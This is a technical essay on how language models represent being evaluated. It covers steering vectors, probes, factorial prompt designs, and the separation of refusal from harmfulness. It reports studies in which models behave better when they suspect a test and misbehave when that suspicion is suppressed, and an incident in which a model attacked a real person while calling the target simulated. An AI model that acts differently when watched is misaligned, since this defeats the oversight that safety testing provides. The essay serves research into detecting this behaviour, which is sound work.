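Take an invented case in which the five directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The imbalances are 0.9 for fiction, 0.5 for implausibility, 0.4 for evaluation, 0.8 for low stakes and 0.3 for benign intent. The length of v is then

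√(0.81 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09) = √1.95 ≈ 1.40

The cosine similarity between v and each variable's direction is its imbalance divided by this length.

| Variable | Imbalance | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Low stakes | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Implausibility | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Evaluation | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Benign intent | 0.3 | 0.21 |

An experimenter studying evaluation awareness might call v the "evaluation direction", although it is 73 degrees from the true evaluation direction and closer to the directions for three other variables. The experimenter would not discover the mistake from a high probe accuracy. The two groups' average scores differ by 1.40 along v and by only 0.40 along the true evaluation direction, so if the noise is the same in all directions, v separates these prompts much better.

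Steering with v could even suggest that evaluation has the opposite of its real effect. Suppose that one unit of evaluation lowers a model's compliance by 20 percentage points, one unit of low stakes raises it by 15, and the other variables have no effect. Adding v changes compliance by 0.4 × (−20) + 0.8 × 15 = +4 points, so "evaluation awareness" seems to make the model more compliant. Now suppose a second model differs only in that one unit of low stakes raises compliance by 5 points. Adding v changes its compliance by −8 + 4 = −4 points. The experimenter would conclude that awareness has opposite effects in the two models, although evaluation has the same effect in both. This could explain some of the disagreement between QwQ and Qwen3.

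But mixing alone can't explain Qwen3's response to the two edits. If every variable has a steady effect, their combined effect is steady too, so subtracting v must have the opposite effect from adding it. Explaining Qwen3's response also requires a plateau, a change in the mixture, or a side effect.

The directions in an actual model are probably not at right angles, which makes the mixture harder to recover. If the fiction and evaluation directions had a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between v and evaluation would rise from 0.29 to 0.56, with the imbalances unchanged. The variables may also interact, for example if a fictional frame lowers the stakes only when the text contains no usable method. A trained classifier such as Abdelnabi and Salem's weights the directions somewhat differently from a simple subtraction, since it can give less weight to noisy ones. But it still cannot separate variables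 that always change together in its training examples, and only a design that varies each factor separately can do that.

### Splitting a direction, and choosing its opposite

*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* includes an attempt to separate a mixed direction into its parts. The original vector for automated grading combined who does the grading (a program or a person) with the criterion (correctness or quality). The experimenter made a vector for each part and removed its overlap with the other. The table gives results for steering at strengths of −0.1 and +0.1. The first two result columns come from scenarios in which the model can let someone die or leak information, and the last is a measure of reward hacking.

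| Vector | Murder | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 13 / 23 |
| Evaluator only | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 12 / 23 |
| Criterion only | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 18 / 15 |
| Random | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 18 / 17 |

The criterion vector reproduced much of the original vector's effect on murder, while the evaluator vector had no effect on it. For reward hacking, the evaluator vector reproduced the whole effect, and the criterion vector had a slight effect in the opposite direction. An experimenter with only the original vector would have attributed both effects to "automated grading".

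The random vector changed the leaking score by 0.16, as much as the original vector did but in the opposite direction. The original vector's effect on leaking could therefore be an accident of steering. Its effect on murder (0.34) and the criterion vector's effect on leaking (0.42) were larger, but a single random vector gives only a rough idea of how large such accidents can be.

What a contrast measures also depends on what is chosen as the opposite. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker in evaluations. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, but adding a statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper suggests that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time, so the second statement doesn't rule out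 a test. "Evaluation minus deployment" and "evaluation minus no evaluation" are therefore different contrasts. Abdelnabi and Salem used a third, between talking about a test and getting on with the task.

### Fake and fictional content in Claude

In the experiment where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, Anthropic had suppressed some features that did not concern evaluation. According to Hobbhahn's talk, the system card (the report released with the model) gives the suppressed features labels such as fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety.

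Hobbhahn says the increase in misbehaviour is what one would expect if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, but that questions about causality remain. The labels cover several variables. A phishing email, for example, is fake and suspicious, but also real in that somebody may send it to a victim. Suppressing a feature that responds to such emails could make a model less likely to detect bad intent, so it might misbehave more for reasons unrelated to testing.

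Another possible explanation is that steering against these features partly undoes alignment training, since Anthropic selected features that the training had strengthened. According to the talk, steering tends to make Sonnet 4.5 more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. A model could lose some of its good behaviour along with its suspicion, without either loss causing the other. A useful control would be to suppress features that training had strengthened to a similar extent but that are unrelated to unreality.

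Later work used vectors built from contrasts between prompts. Zhuang and Aranguri cite the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as examples of steering to suppress evaluation awareness in safety tests, and criticise treating this awareness as a single quantity. According to the news site gentic.news, a team that replicated the Opus 4.6 method applied vectors at every layer in the blackmail scenario and found that control vectors changed behaviour as much as the vectors designed for evaluation awareness. This makes such steering difficult to interpret. The team also monitored performance on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged the model. Such tests can't replace control vectors, because a model can remain competent while an irrelevant vector changes its behaviour.

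If unrelated vectors change the rate of blackmail as much as Anthropic's vectors do, a change in that rate is weak evidence that evaluation awareness caused it. The replication does not show that Anthropic's vectors fail to represent evaluation awareness, since a vector can represent it correctly and still change behaviour for other reasons.

### Fiction versus real in Kimi-K2.5

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested whether such contrasts work in another developer's model. The researchers chose Kimi-K2.5, the open-weight model that showed the most evaluation awareness in their survey, and tried nine ways of building a steering vector from contrasting examples. Of the four they took from the system cards for Claude models, only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred to Kimi, and steering with it affected both the model's evaluation awareness and its harmfulness.

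One explanation is that awareness itself changes how harmfully Kimi behaves. Another, based on the weighted sum, is that the fictional and real examples probably differ in stakes too. For instance, the fictional examples may describe violence that hurts nobody, while the real ones describe ordinary events. A vector built from them would then combine unreality with permission to cause harm, and adding it would affect both.

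The same paper introduces an "eval-awareness nudge", a vector that could make Kimi more or less aware of being evaluated. Harm fell at every strength the researchers tried, in both directions. This is some evidence against a fixed link between awareness and harm, because with such a link, raising and lowering awareness should have had opposite effects. The researchers suggest that the vector captures the model's tendency to talk about evaluation more than its harmfulness.

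Steering Kimi with the nudge reduced harm in either direction, whereas neither edit to Qwen3 made that model more cautious. General disruption could explain Kimi's result, because harmful behaviour in these scenarios often takes several coherent steps, which a slightly impaired model might not complete. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this. If they also reduced harm, we would learn little from the reduction about what the nudge represents, although the nudge could still be a good way to control how often Kimi mentions a test.

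## Whether the five variables reduce to one

Mixing five variables in one steering vector is a mistake only if the model represents them separately. If it has a single representation of whether an action is real, an experimenter who varies all five at once may have found it.

### The argument for one variable

The argument has three premises. First, what matters to an agent is whether its action will have the consequences it appears to have. A forged reference endangers patients only if a hospital relies on it. Second, fiction, implausibility and testing all lower the probability of those consequences. A forged reference in a novel, to a hospital on the Moon or in a benchmark usually harms no patients. Third, a model deciding what to do needs that probability but not the reason for it, so training could teach the model a single summary of these factors.

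The summary variable would be p, the probability of harm, in the expected harm p × h, where h is the size of the harm. Benign intent usually lowers p too. On the strictest version of the thesis, the model tracks only the product p × h.

Some evidence supports shared representations of this kind. Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier work in which directions for suppressing evaluation awareness overlapped with directions for user intent. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found a single axis of harmful behaviour that helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred poorly. Behaviours that researchers probe separately can therefore share a factor, though the factor in this paper concerns harm, not realness.

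### Objections to the premises

The first premise leaves out rules. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacking a target outside the assigned task breaks a model's instructions even if the target is simulated. Models may also care less about consequences than the premise assumes. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether a forbidden action would work had little effect on how often models took it. A defender can reply that the thesis is only about what a model could learn, which is easier to defend but less interesting, since a model could learn many things.

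The second premise has exceptions. A method that works still works when it appears in a novel, so fiction doesn't always lower p. Testing doesn't always lower it either. The Mythos investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, a Claude model, tried to attack a real person during a cybersecurity evaluation and wrongly described that person as simulated. The model was being tested, but its action could still have done harm. Tests also have consequences because a developer may retrain or withhold a model that fails.

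The third premise faces the most serious objection. Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it suspected a puzzle or a simulation. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a similar split. Gemini played the part of a misaligned AI in scenarios it recognised as fictional, but it usually acted more safely when it recognised a test. Sometimes it misbehaved because it concluded that its ability to deceive was being tested. All these suspicions lower p, so a model that kept only p should respond the same way to each of them.

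A defender could reply that p may affect behaviour in different directions at different levels. A model might be most careful when it half-suspects that a scenario is unreal, and play along once it is sure. A suspected safety test and a suspected game would then differ only in p. Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment with Qwen3-32B is evidence against this. They inserted remarks about being tested into the model's reasoning, and it refused 21.9 percentage points less often when the remark described a test of following complex instructions than when it described a test of the ability to refuse. Both remarks express about the same degree of suspicion, so the difference probably comes from the stated purpose of the test, although mentioning refusal may itself have prompted the model to refuse.

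The Mythos investigation treats two suspicions separately for this reason. A test may overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use if the model thinks its environment is simulated, but understate it if the model thinks somebody is testing its alignment. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, models with visible reasoning seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes with hazardous tasks. They rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although the camera images weren't photorealistic. This is weak evidence that models represent the two suspicions separately, because a model may not mention something obvious.

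Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested a prediction of the single-variable view more directly. If realness is a single scale, telling a model "this is a real situation" should raise p and telling it that a grader will assess the response should lower p, so the two statements should have opposite effects. The paper reports how often 35 open models complied with harmful requests under these and other framings. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, and it fell with both statements, to 12.2% and 13.2% respectively. Two other framings left the average within 0.1 points of the original, so it is unlikely that just any added text would have lowered compliance. These are averages, so some models may have responded to only one of the two statements.

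Framing a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B, as the single-variable view would predict, but average compliance across models hardly changed.

Evaluation awareness may itself be several variables. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to it across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed. But these correlations are between models, so each model could still have a single internal variable that affects the measures to different degrees in different models.

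### A summary alongside its inputs

These objections count against a model that keeps only p. They don't rule out a model that calculates p and also keeps the information it came from. A bank can reduce a customer's income, debts and payment history to one credit score and still use the separate records for other decisions. A model could likewise use p to judge whether a letter will hurt anyone, and use its suspicion about a grader to decide how to present the answer.

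Research on truth provides a precedent. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including empirical facts and facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. A probe for any one kind worked well on the other four, but was near chance at detecting answers the model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. After removing the most general directions, the researchers still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the others.

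Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist. In their steering experiments, the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general one slightly worsened its performance. A summary of realness could likewise be readable in a model but have little effect on its behavior.

### Why a perfect reasoner's judgments would be correlated

Even a perfect reasoner that kept all five variables separate would make correlated judgments about them, because the facts are correlated. In an invented example of 100,000 interactions, 5% are tests, and a grave dilemma appears in 20% of the tests and 0.1% of the real uses.

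| | All interactions | Interactions with a grave dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Real uses | 95,000 | 95 |

Of the 1,095 dilemmas, 1,000 occur in tests, so seeing a dilemma raises the reasoner's estimate that it is in a test from 5% to 1,000 / 1,095, or about 91%. The high stakes raised the estimate without any quiz format or mention of a grader. Probes for stakes and evaluation would therefore have correlated scores on ordinary prompts even if the two variables had separate representations.

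The reasoner should still be careful. If a real case would cause 1,000 units of harm, the remaining chance of about 9% that this case is real gives an expected harm of about 87 units. A request that is certainly real but could do only 10 units of harm deserves much less caution. A model that concluded "this is a test" and ignored the remaining chance would treat the expected harm as zero.

The answer depends heavily on how common such dilemmas are in real use. If they appeared in 1% of real uses instead of 0.1%, the probability of a test would fall to about 51%, and the expected harm would rise to about 487 units. Details that are hard to fake would also make a test less likely.

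Experimenters have trouble separating the effects of stakes and evaluation. They can vary the cues for each independently, but a model that reasons well will still become more suspicious that it is being evaluated when the stakes rise.

### All 32 combinations, or half of them

A *factorial experiment* varies several factors together, so that the levels of each can be compared while the others are held constant or balanced. For the forged reference, each of the five variables could have two levels.

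| Factor | Level −1 | Level +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fictionality | The user wants the letter itself | The letter is for a novel |
| Plausibility | The employer is on Earth | The employer is on the Moon |
| Evaluation | The prompt does not mention a test | The prompt says that this is a test |
| Stakes | The job is cashier | The job is anaesthetist |
| Intent | The user trains recruiters | The user means to cheat an employer |

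If each variable has two levels, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A variable's *main effect* is its average effect across the levels of the others. Two variables *interact* if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose a model refuses 40% of earnest requests about cashiers and 70% of those about anaesthetists, but 20% and 30% when the same requests are for a novel. Higher stakes raise the refusal rate by 30 points in earnest requests and by 10 points in requests for a novel, so the main effect of stakes is 20 points. Stakes and fictionality interact because the two increases differ. A model that tracks p × h could produce this pattern, since h matters less when p is low.

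Researchers already use factorial designs for prompts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crossed three levels each of format, persona and urgency, making 27 conditions, to find combinations that harmed performance more than the separate effects would predict.

Interactions take more data to estimate than main effects. With 50 independent answers for each of the 32 combinations and a refusal rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a main effect and 10 for an interaction, which is the difference between two effects. Halving either margin would take four times as many answers.

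An experimenter can also run a *half fraction* of 16 combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to test five changes to how a small language model is built and trained. Sengupta coded each change as +1 when on and −1 when off, and kept the combinations whose five values multiplied to +1, which are those with one, three or five changes on.

This half fraction makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. Each main effect is mixed with the interaction of the other four factors, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three. For example, the interaction of fictionality and evaluation would be indistinguishable from the interaction of plausibility, stakes and intent. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that such a *resolution V* design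 still separates main effects and pairwise interactions from one another. Their estimates are therefore correct if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

Repeating the runs doesn't remove this ambiguity. Sengupta ran every combination twice, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.996. That shows the estimates are precise, but not which of the aliased effects produced them.

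For the forged reference, the other half fraction would be better, because Sengupta's rule would leave out the case safety evaluators care most about. In that case, a cheat earnestly requests an anaesthetist's reference on Earth, with no mention of a test. Two factors are at +1 and the other three at −1, so the five values multiply to −1. An experimenter who keeps the combinations with that product will include this case.

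The half fraction's assumption that higher interactions are negligible in whatever the experimenter measures is also risky here, because the single-variable thesis gives us a reason to expect them. Suppose that fiction, implausibility and a test each halve p, and that the expected harm starts at 100. Any one of them lowers it to 50, and all three lower it to 12.5. Adding up the separate effects would predict 100 − 150 = −50, which is impossible. Multiplication creates large interactions, although they disappear if we measure expected harm on a logarithmic scale.

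Half fractions make most sense when each combination takes a lot of work to set up, as it would if each required a simulated hospital. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff each received one of 32 versions of feedback, out of 64 possible. The researchers chose a half fraction for logistical reasons. Short prompts take little work, so an experimenter might as well use all 32 combinations of the five variables.

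When there are too many factors to test every combination, researchers can sample combinations at random. The 12 factors in *Propensity Inference* have more than 7 million possible combinations, so Järviniemi and colleagues sampled each factor's value independently. Their main statistical model adds the factors' separate effects on the log odds of misconduct, without interaction terms. It can estimate each factor's average influence, but a test of the single-variable thesis would also need the interactions.

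### Checking the prompts

A *manipulation check* measures whether a change in wording moved the intended variable without changing the others. Raters who don't know the purpose of the experiment could score each prompt on all five variables. The question for each variable needs to follow its definition closely. For stakes, raters should score the lunar anaesthetist as though the hospital existed, because otherwise their scores will partly measure plausibility.

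A real-versus-hypothetical contrast can easily fail such a check. Nayan and colleagues ran 2,587 pairs of real and hypothetical prompts on a small reasoning model. In the hypothetical versions, remarks suggesting that the model suspected a test rose from 1.7% to 3.9%, and remarks about hypotheticals rose from 12.0% to 23.3%. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, which could be explained by suspicion of a test, suspicion that the scenario was hypothetical, or lower stakes.

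Matching prompts on style and length helps, but it doesn't equalise the other variables. In the 16 matched pairs from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, telling a model that it is talking to an evaluator also suggests that nobody will use the answer.

Rewriting prompts can introduce new differences. When Devbunova had a model turn user requests into benchmark questions, some of the rewritten prompts contained an answer by mistake. This hid much of the effect of format. Her probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluations before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

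The experimenter should also avoid adjusting the prompts until one combination gives an interesting result. Suppose someone edits a high-stakes prompt until the model misbehaves, then writes a low-stakes version and finds less misconduct. Some of the difference will come from selecting an unusually effective high-stakes prompt. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their edits on randomly chosen combinations of factors.

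None of these checks can stop a good reasoner from suspecting a test when the stakes rise. The factorial design partly solves this problem, because half of its prompts are openly labeled as tests. If the model believes the label, raising the stakes can't make it much more suspicious, so any effect of stakes in those prompts would have to come mostly from something else.

Some combinations are also hard to write coherently. Someone can admit to planning a fraud while asking for a chapter of a novel, but the prompt would need to explain why. That explanation is a new cue that may make the request look like a test. In the Mythos investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues combined edits to a model's notes at random but allowed only compatible combinations.

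Leaving out incoherent combinations can make the variables correlated. If the experimenter drops the eight prompts that are both fictional and fraudulent, every remaining fictional prompt has a benign purpose. Fictionality and fraudulent intent then have a correlation of −0.5 across the other 24 prompts, and their interaction cannot be estimated. Adding similar background explanations to all 32 prompts would keep the design balanced but make them all less natural. The experimenter could also choose a different task.

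### Testing each probe on the other variables

An experimenter can use the same prompts to study representations by training a probe for each variable, with the other four balanced, and testing it on all five. In this invented table of AUROCs, rows give the variable each probe was trained on and columns give the variable it was tested on. A score above 0.5 means the probe treats fictional, implausible, test, low-stakes and benign prompts as alike.

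| | Fictionality | Plausibility | Evaluation | Stakes | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictionality** | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| **Plausibility** | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| **Evaluation** | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| **Stakes** | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| **Intent** | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Fictionality, plausibility and evaluation have something in common here, while intent is nearly independent. The evaluation probe scores 0.38 on stakes because it tends to rate high-stakes prompts as more test-like. A perfect reasoner would do the same, so this score doesn't mean that stakes and evaluation are one variable.

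*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) includes a small example of cross-testing. It trained probes for harmful behaviour and for models' self-assessments. Both kinds of probe worked across fine-tuned models, but neither reliably predicted what the other measured, and their directions were almost at right angles.

Ying and colleagues point out that poor transfer between two probes doesn't rule out a shared direction. Each probe may rely on a strong signal specific to its own variable and give little weight to a weaker shared one. They also found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives less weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%.

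Good performance by a probe trained on all the variables does not prove that they share a common factor either. Suppose fictionality moves a model's activations by three units in one direction, evaluation moves them by three units in a perpendicular direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. A fictionality probe will score 0.50 on evaluation, which is chance, but a probe that points halfway between the two directions will score about 0.93 on both. Ying and colleagues count a direction as general if it classifies well across all their datasets, and a sum of unrelated directions can meet that standard.

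A stricter test is to train a probe on four variables and test it on the fifth. If all five are unrelated, the probe should score near 0.5, because the sum of four directions contains no information about the fifth. If they share a component, the probe should score higher.

### What would favour one variable, five or a hierarchy

Behaviour provides another test. If a single variable controls everything, each factor can affect behaviour only by changing that variable. Suppose a fictional framing lowers refusals by 20 points and warnings to the user by 10. If a statement that the prompt is a test lowers refusals by 10 points, it should then lower warnings by about 5. If it increases warnings instead, one variable is not enough. The proportions apply only while the effects are roughly linear, but the directions should still match unless behaviour reverses at some level of the variable.

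In a hierarchy, the model would have both a shared summary and the more specific variables that feed into it.

| Test | One variable | Five variables | A hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on one variable, test it on another | Works about as well as on its own variable | Near chance, apart from inferences such as stakes to evaluation | Works for some pairs |
| Train on four, test on the fifth | Works well | Near chance, with the same exception | Works partly |
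| Erase the shared direction, then look for each variable | Finds little | There is no shared direction to erase | Still finds the specific variables |
| Compare the factors' effects on several behaviours | Same proportions throughout | Different proportions | Same proportions for some behaviours only |

The results for Gemini, for Qwen3-32B and for the two framings that lowered compliance are hard to reconcile with the first column. They fit either of the other two, because none of these experiments looked for a shared direction and then tested what remained after removing it. The answer may also differ between layers of the same model. If probes for fictionality and evaluation transfer poorly in early layers and well in later ones, the model may be combining the variables as it approaches a decision. Steering along the shared direction in the later layers would then show whether the decision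 depends on it.

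## Whether a sense of realness can be separated from refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request, and an evaluator thinks it did so only because it suspected a test. The evaluator could remove the suspicion and see whether the model still refuses. The result means little if removing the suspicion also weakens refusal in some other way. Researchers call properties like suspicion and refusal "separable" or "entangled", but these words can describe four different findings.

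### Four senses of "separable"

For suspicion of a test and refusal, the four senses are:

- *Separately readable.* A probe can read one property while the experimenter holds the other fixed. For example, it can pick out the runs with suspicion among runs that all end in refusal.
- *Nearly orthogonal.* The directions for the two properties are almost at right angles.
- *Independently changeable.* Changing one property leaves the other as it was.
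- *Unused by the decision.* The model would decide the same way whatever the value of the property.

A toy model with two numbers per token shows that two properties can be read separately even when their directions overlap. Suppose suspicion adds (1, 0) to the activations and a coming refusal adds (0.8, 0.6), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.8 and a run with both is at (1.8, 0.6). The second number is 0.6 when a refusal is coming and 0 otherwise, whatever the model suspects. The first number minus four thirds of the second is 1 for runs with suspicion and 0 for the others, whether or not they end in refusal. The two properties could also be changed independently, since adding (1, 0) doesn't affect the second number.

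Suppose the first number now represents suspicion and the second represents refusal. The directions are orthogonal, and a probe can read each property perfectly. But if the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, a run at (4, 1) has a refusal signal of 1 + 2 = 3. Erasing the suspicion lowers that signal to 1, so a model that refuses when the signal is above 2 will now comply.

A decision can also depend on two properties even when each can be changed without changing the other. Suppose a model refuses when perceived harm plus suspicion exceeds 5. If each is 3, the model refuses. Erasing the suspicion leaves perceived harm at 3, but the total drops from 6 to 3, so the model complies.

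A direction that represents nothing can also be nearly orthogonal to refusal. Feng and colleagues note that in a model with 5,120 numbers per token, a random vector has an expected absolute cosine of only about 0.011 with any fixed direction. Small changes along such a vector may leave refusal unchanged, but the vector carries no information for a probe to detect.

### Orthogonal directions in real models

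Later layers do link orthogonal directions in practice. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction r that affects refusal and is exactly orthogonal to the usual refusal direction v. Within a layer, erasing v cannot change how strongly r is present in the activations x:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x, because r · v = 0

They then erased each direction separately throughout the model and measured how closely the activations for 128 harmful instructions still pointed along the other. Erasing either one weakened the other in the later layers.

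Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that come close to this standard at the last token of the prompt. Refusal still depended on all of them, even though they were nearly independent of one another.

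Whether two directions seem separable may also depend on whether an experimenter adds or erases them. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding any of the 11 directions from Joad and colleagues had about the same effect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two directions in the same model, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing questions about the model itself. They are about 75 degrees apart, and erasing along each mainly reduced its own kind of refusal.

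A property that is easy to detect in a model's activations may still be hard to change without side effects. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* compared three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B, including one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The refusal vector separated its two groups of examples best, but the paper calls it "causally brittle" because steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly.

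### Harmfulness and refusal

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found might represent either refusal or harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt to separate refusal from a closely related property, harmfulness, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn. The model has read the full instruction by either position. But models refused harmful instructions less often when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

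At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused, and did the same for harmless ones that it accepted. These two averages were the centres of two clusters. The researchers then took the model's mistakes and checked which centre they were closer to:

s = cos(activations, refused harmful) − cos(activations, accepted harmless)

A positive s means that an instruction's activations are closer to those of the refused harmful instructions. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", which is a harmless question about investing. The activations for such a question should be near those for accepted harmless instructions if they track harmfulness, and near those for refused harmful ones if they track refusal.

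| The model's mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted a harmful instruction | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| It refused a harmless instruction | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore seem to be organised mainly by harmfulness at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers.

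This design is stronger than training a probe on ordinary examples, in which harmfulness and refusal nearly always go together. But the two positions may not have had the same mix of harmful instructions. The models refused almost everything in two of the three harmful datasets, so the researchers relied on the third for enough accepted instructions at the later position. They could find accepted instructions more easily for the earlier position by leaving out the formatting tokens. A difference between datasets could explain part of the reversal for harmful instructions, but it poorly explains the reversal for harmless ones, which all came from XSTest.

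### The reply-inversion task

Because clusters show only what is readable, Zhao and colleagues also tested the effects of two directions, a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

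Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. The researchers needed a task in which detecting harm and refusing would produce different words. They put each instruction after "User wants to" and asked whether the prompt could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that detects harm should then answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement rather than refusal.

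| Direction | Harmless instruction (normal answer "No") | Harmful instruction (normal answer "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Adding it changes the answer to "Certainly" | Subtracting it changes the answer to "No" |
| Refusal | Adding it mostly leaves the answer at "No" | Subtracting it doesn't change the answer to "No" |

So the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment, while the refusal direction seemed to affect how it worded its reply. Consistent with this, subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly".

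One objection is that "No" answers the question, whereas a refusal would decline to answer it, so if the refusal direction only produces "No" here, it may not be about refusal. The researchers reply that they named the direction for its effect, which is to promote words that express refusal in the context, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. Asking each question both ways would help show whether the model has come to see harm or the direction only promotes "No". A model that has come to see harm should answer "Certainly" to "Could this cause harm?" and "No" to "Is this harmless?", while a direction that only promotes "No" would produce it both times.

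Another objection is that the comparison was uneven. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the question. They did this to give the refusal direction the best chance, because it had almost no effect when applied to the instruction alone. This reasonably answers the charge that they handicapped it, but steering over the question may have affected how the model understood the question. In a fairer comparison, they took directions from several token positions and applied them all to the tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the models' judgments most in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

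The wording of the question also differed between models, because these small models sometimes responded to the original instruction instead of the question. Other wordings gave similar results, but choosing a separate wording for each model makes a favourable result easier to find.

"Harmfulness" may not be a single property either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the answer to "No" for all of that category's test instructions, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them. The harmfulness directions may therefore partly represent topic. A detector built from Qwen2's harmfulness clusters also caught only 34% of unsafe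 messages in ToxicChat, which differ from the examples used to build it.

Zhao and colleagues call their work an "existence proof", and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Harmfulness and refusal could be read separately and were nearly orthogonal, at least in Llama 2. Steering along refusal mostly did not change the model's judgment of harm, but steering along harmfulness also changed refusal. We should expect this if the judgment of harm leads to the refusal.

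### Finding the neurons for test awareness

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues studied the corresponding question for evaluation awareness by changing individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the activations passing through the model. QwQ-32B has 64 layers of 27,648 neurons each, or about 1.8 million in total.

The researchers ran QwQ-32B five times on each of 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning and copied out any clause in which the model suspected a test. For each neuron, they compared its activation in the sentences containing these clauses with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They measured the difference with Cohen's d:

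d = (mean in suspicion sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation

A neuron that averages 1.5 in suspicion sentences and 0.5 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has a d of 1.25. The researchers ranked all neurons by the absolute value of d and selected between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top. Only 3 of the 147 suspicion sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the researchers were not simply selecting for sentences that refuse.

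To test what the selected neurons do, they fixed each one at its average activation outside the suspicion sentences, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Without this change, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test, depending on the model (QwQ-32B or one of three versions of OLMo 3). With 5,000 neurons fixed, at most 1.4% did.

The control was a random set with the same number of neurons in each layer, excluding the 50,000 with the largest d. Holding the control neurons each at its own average had little effect on remarks about tests. Neither intervention clearly reduced scores on three tests of general ability, though the samples were small.

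### Refusals in runs that never mention a test

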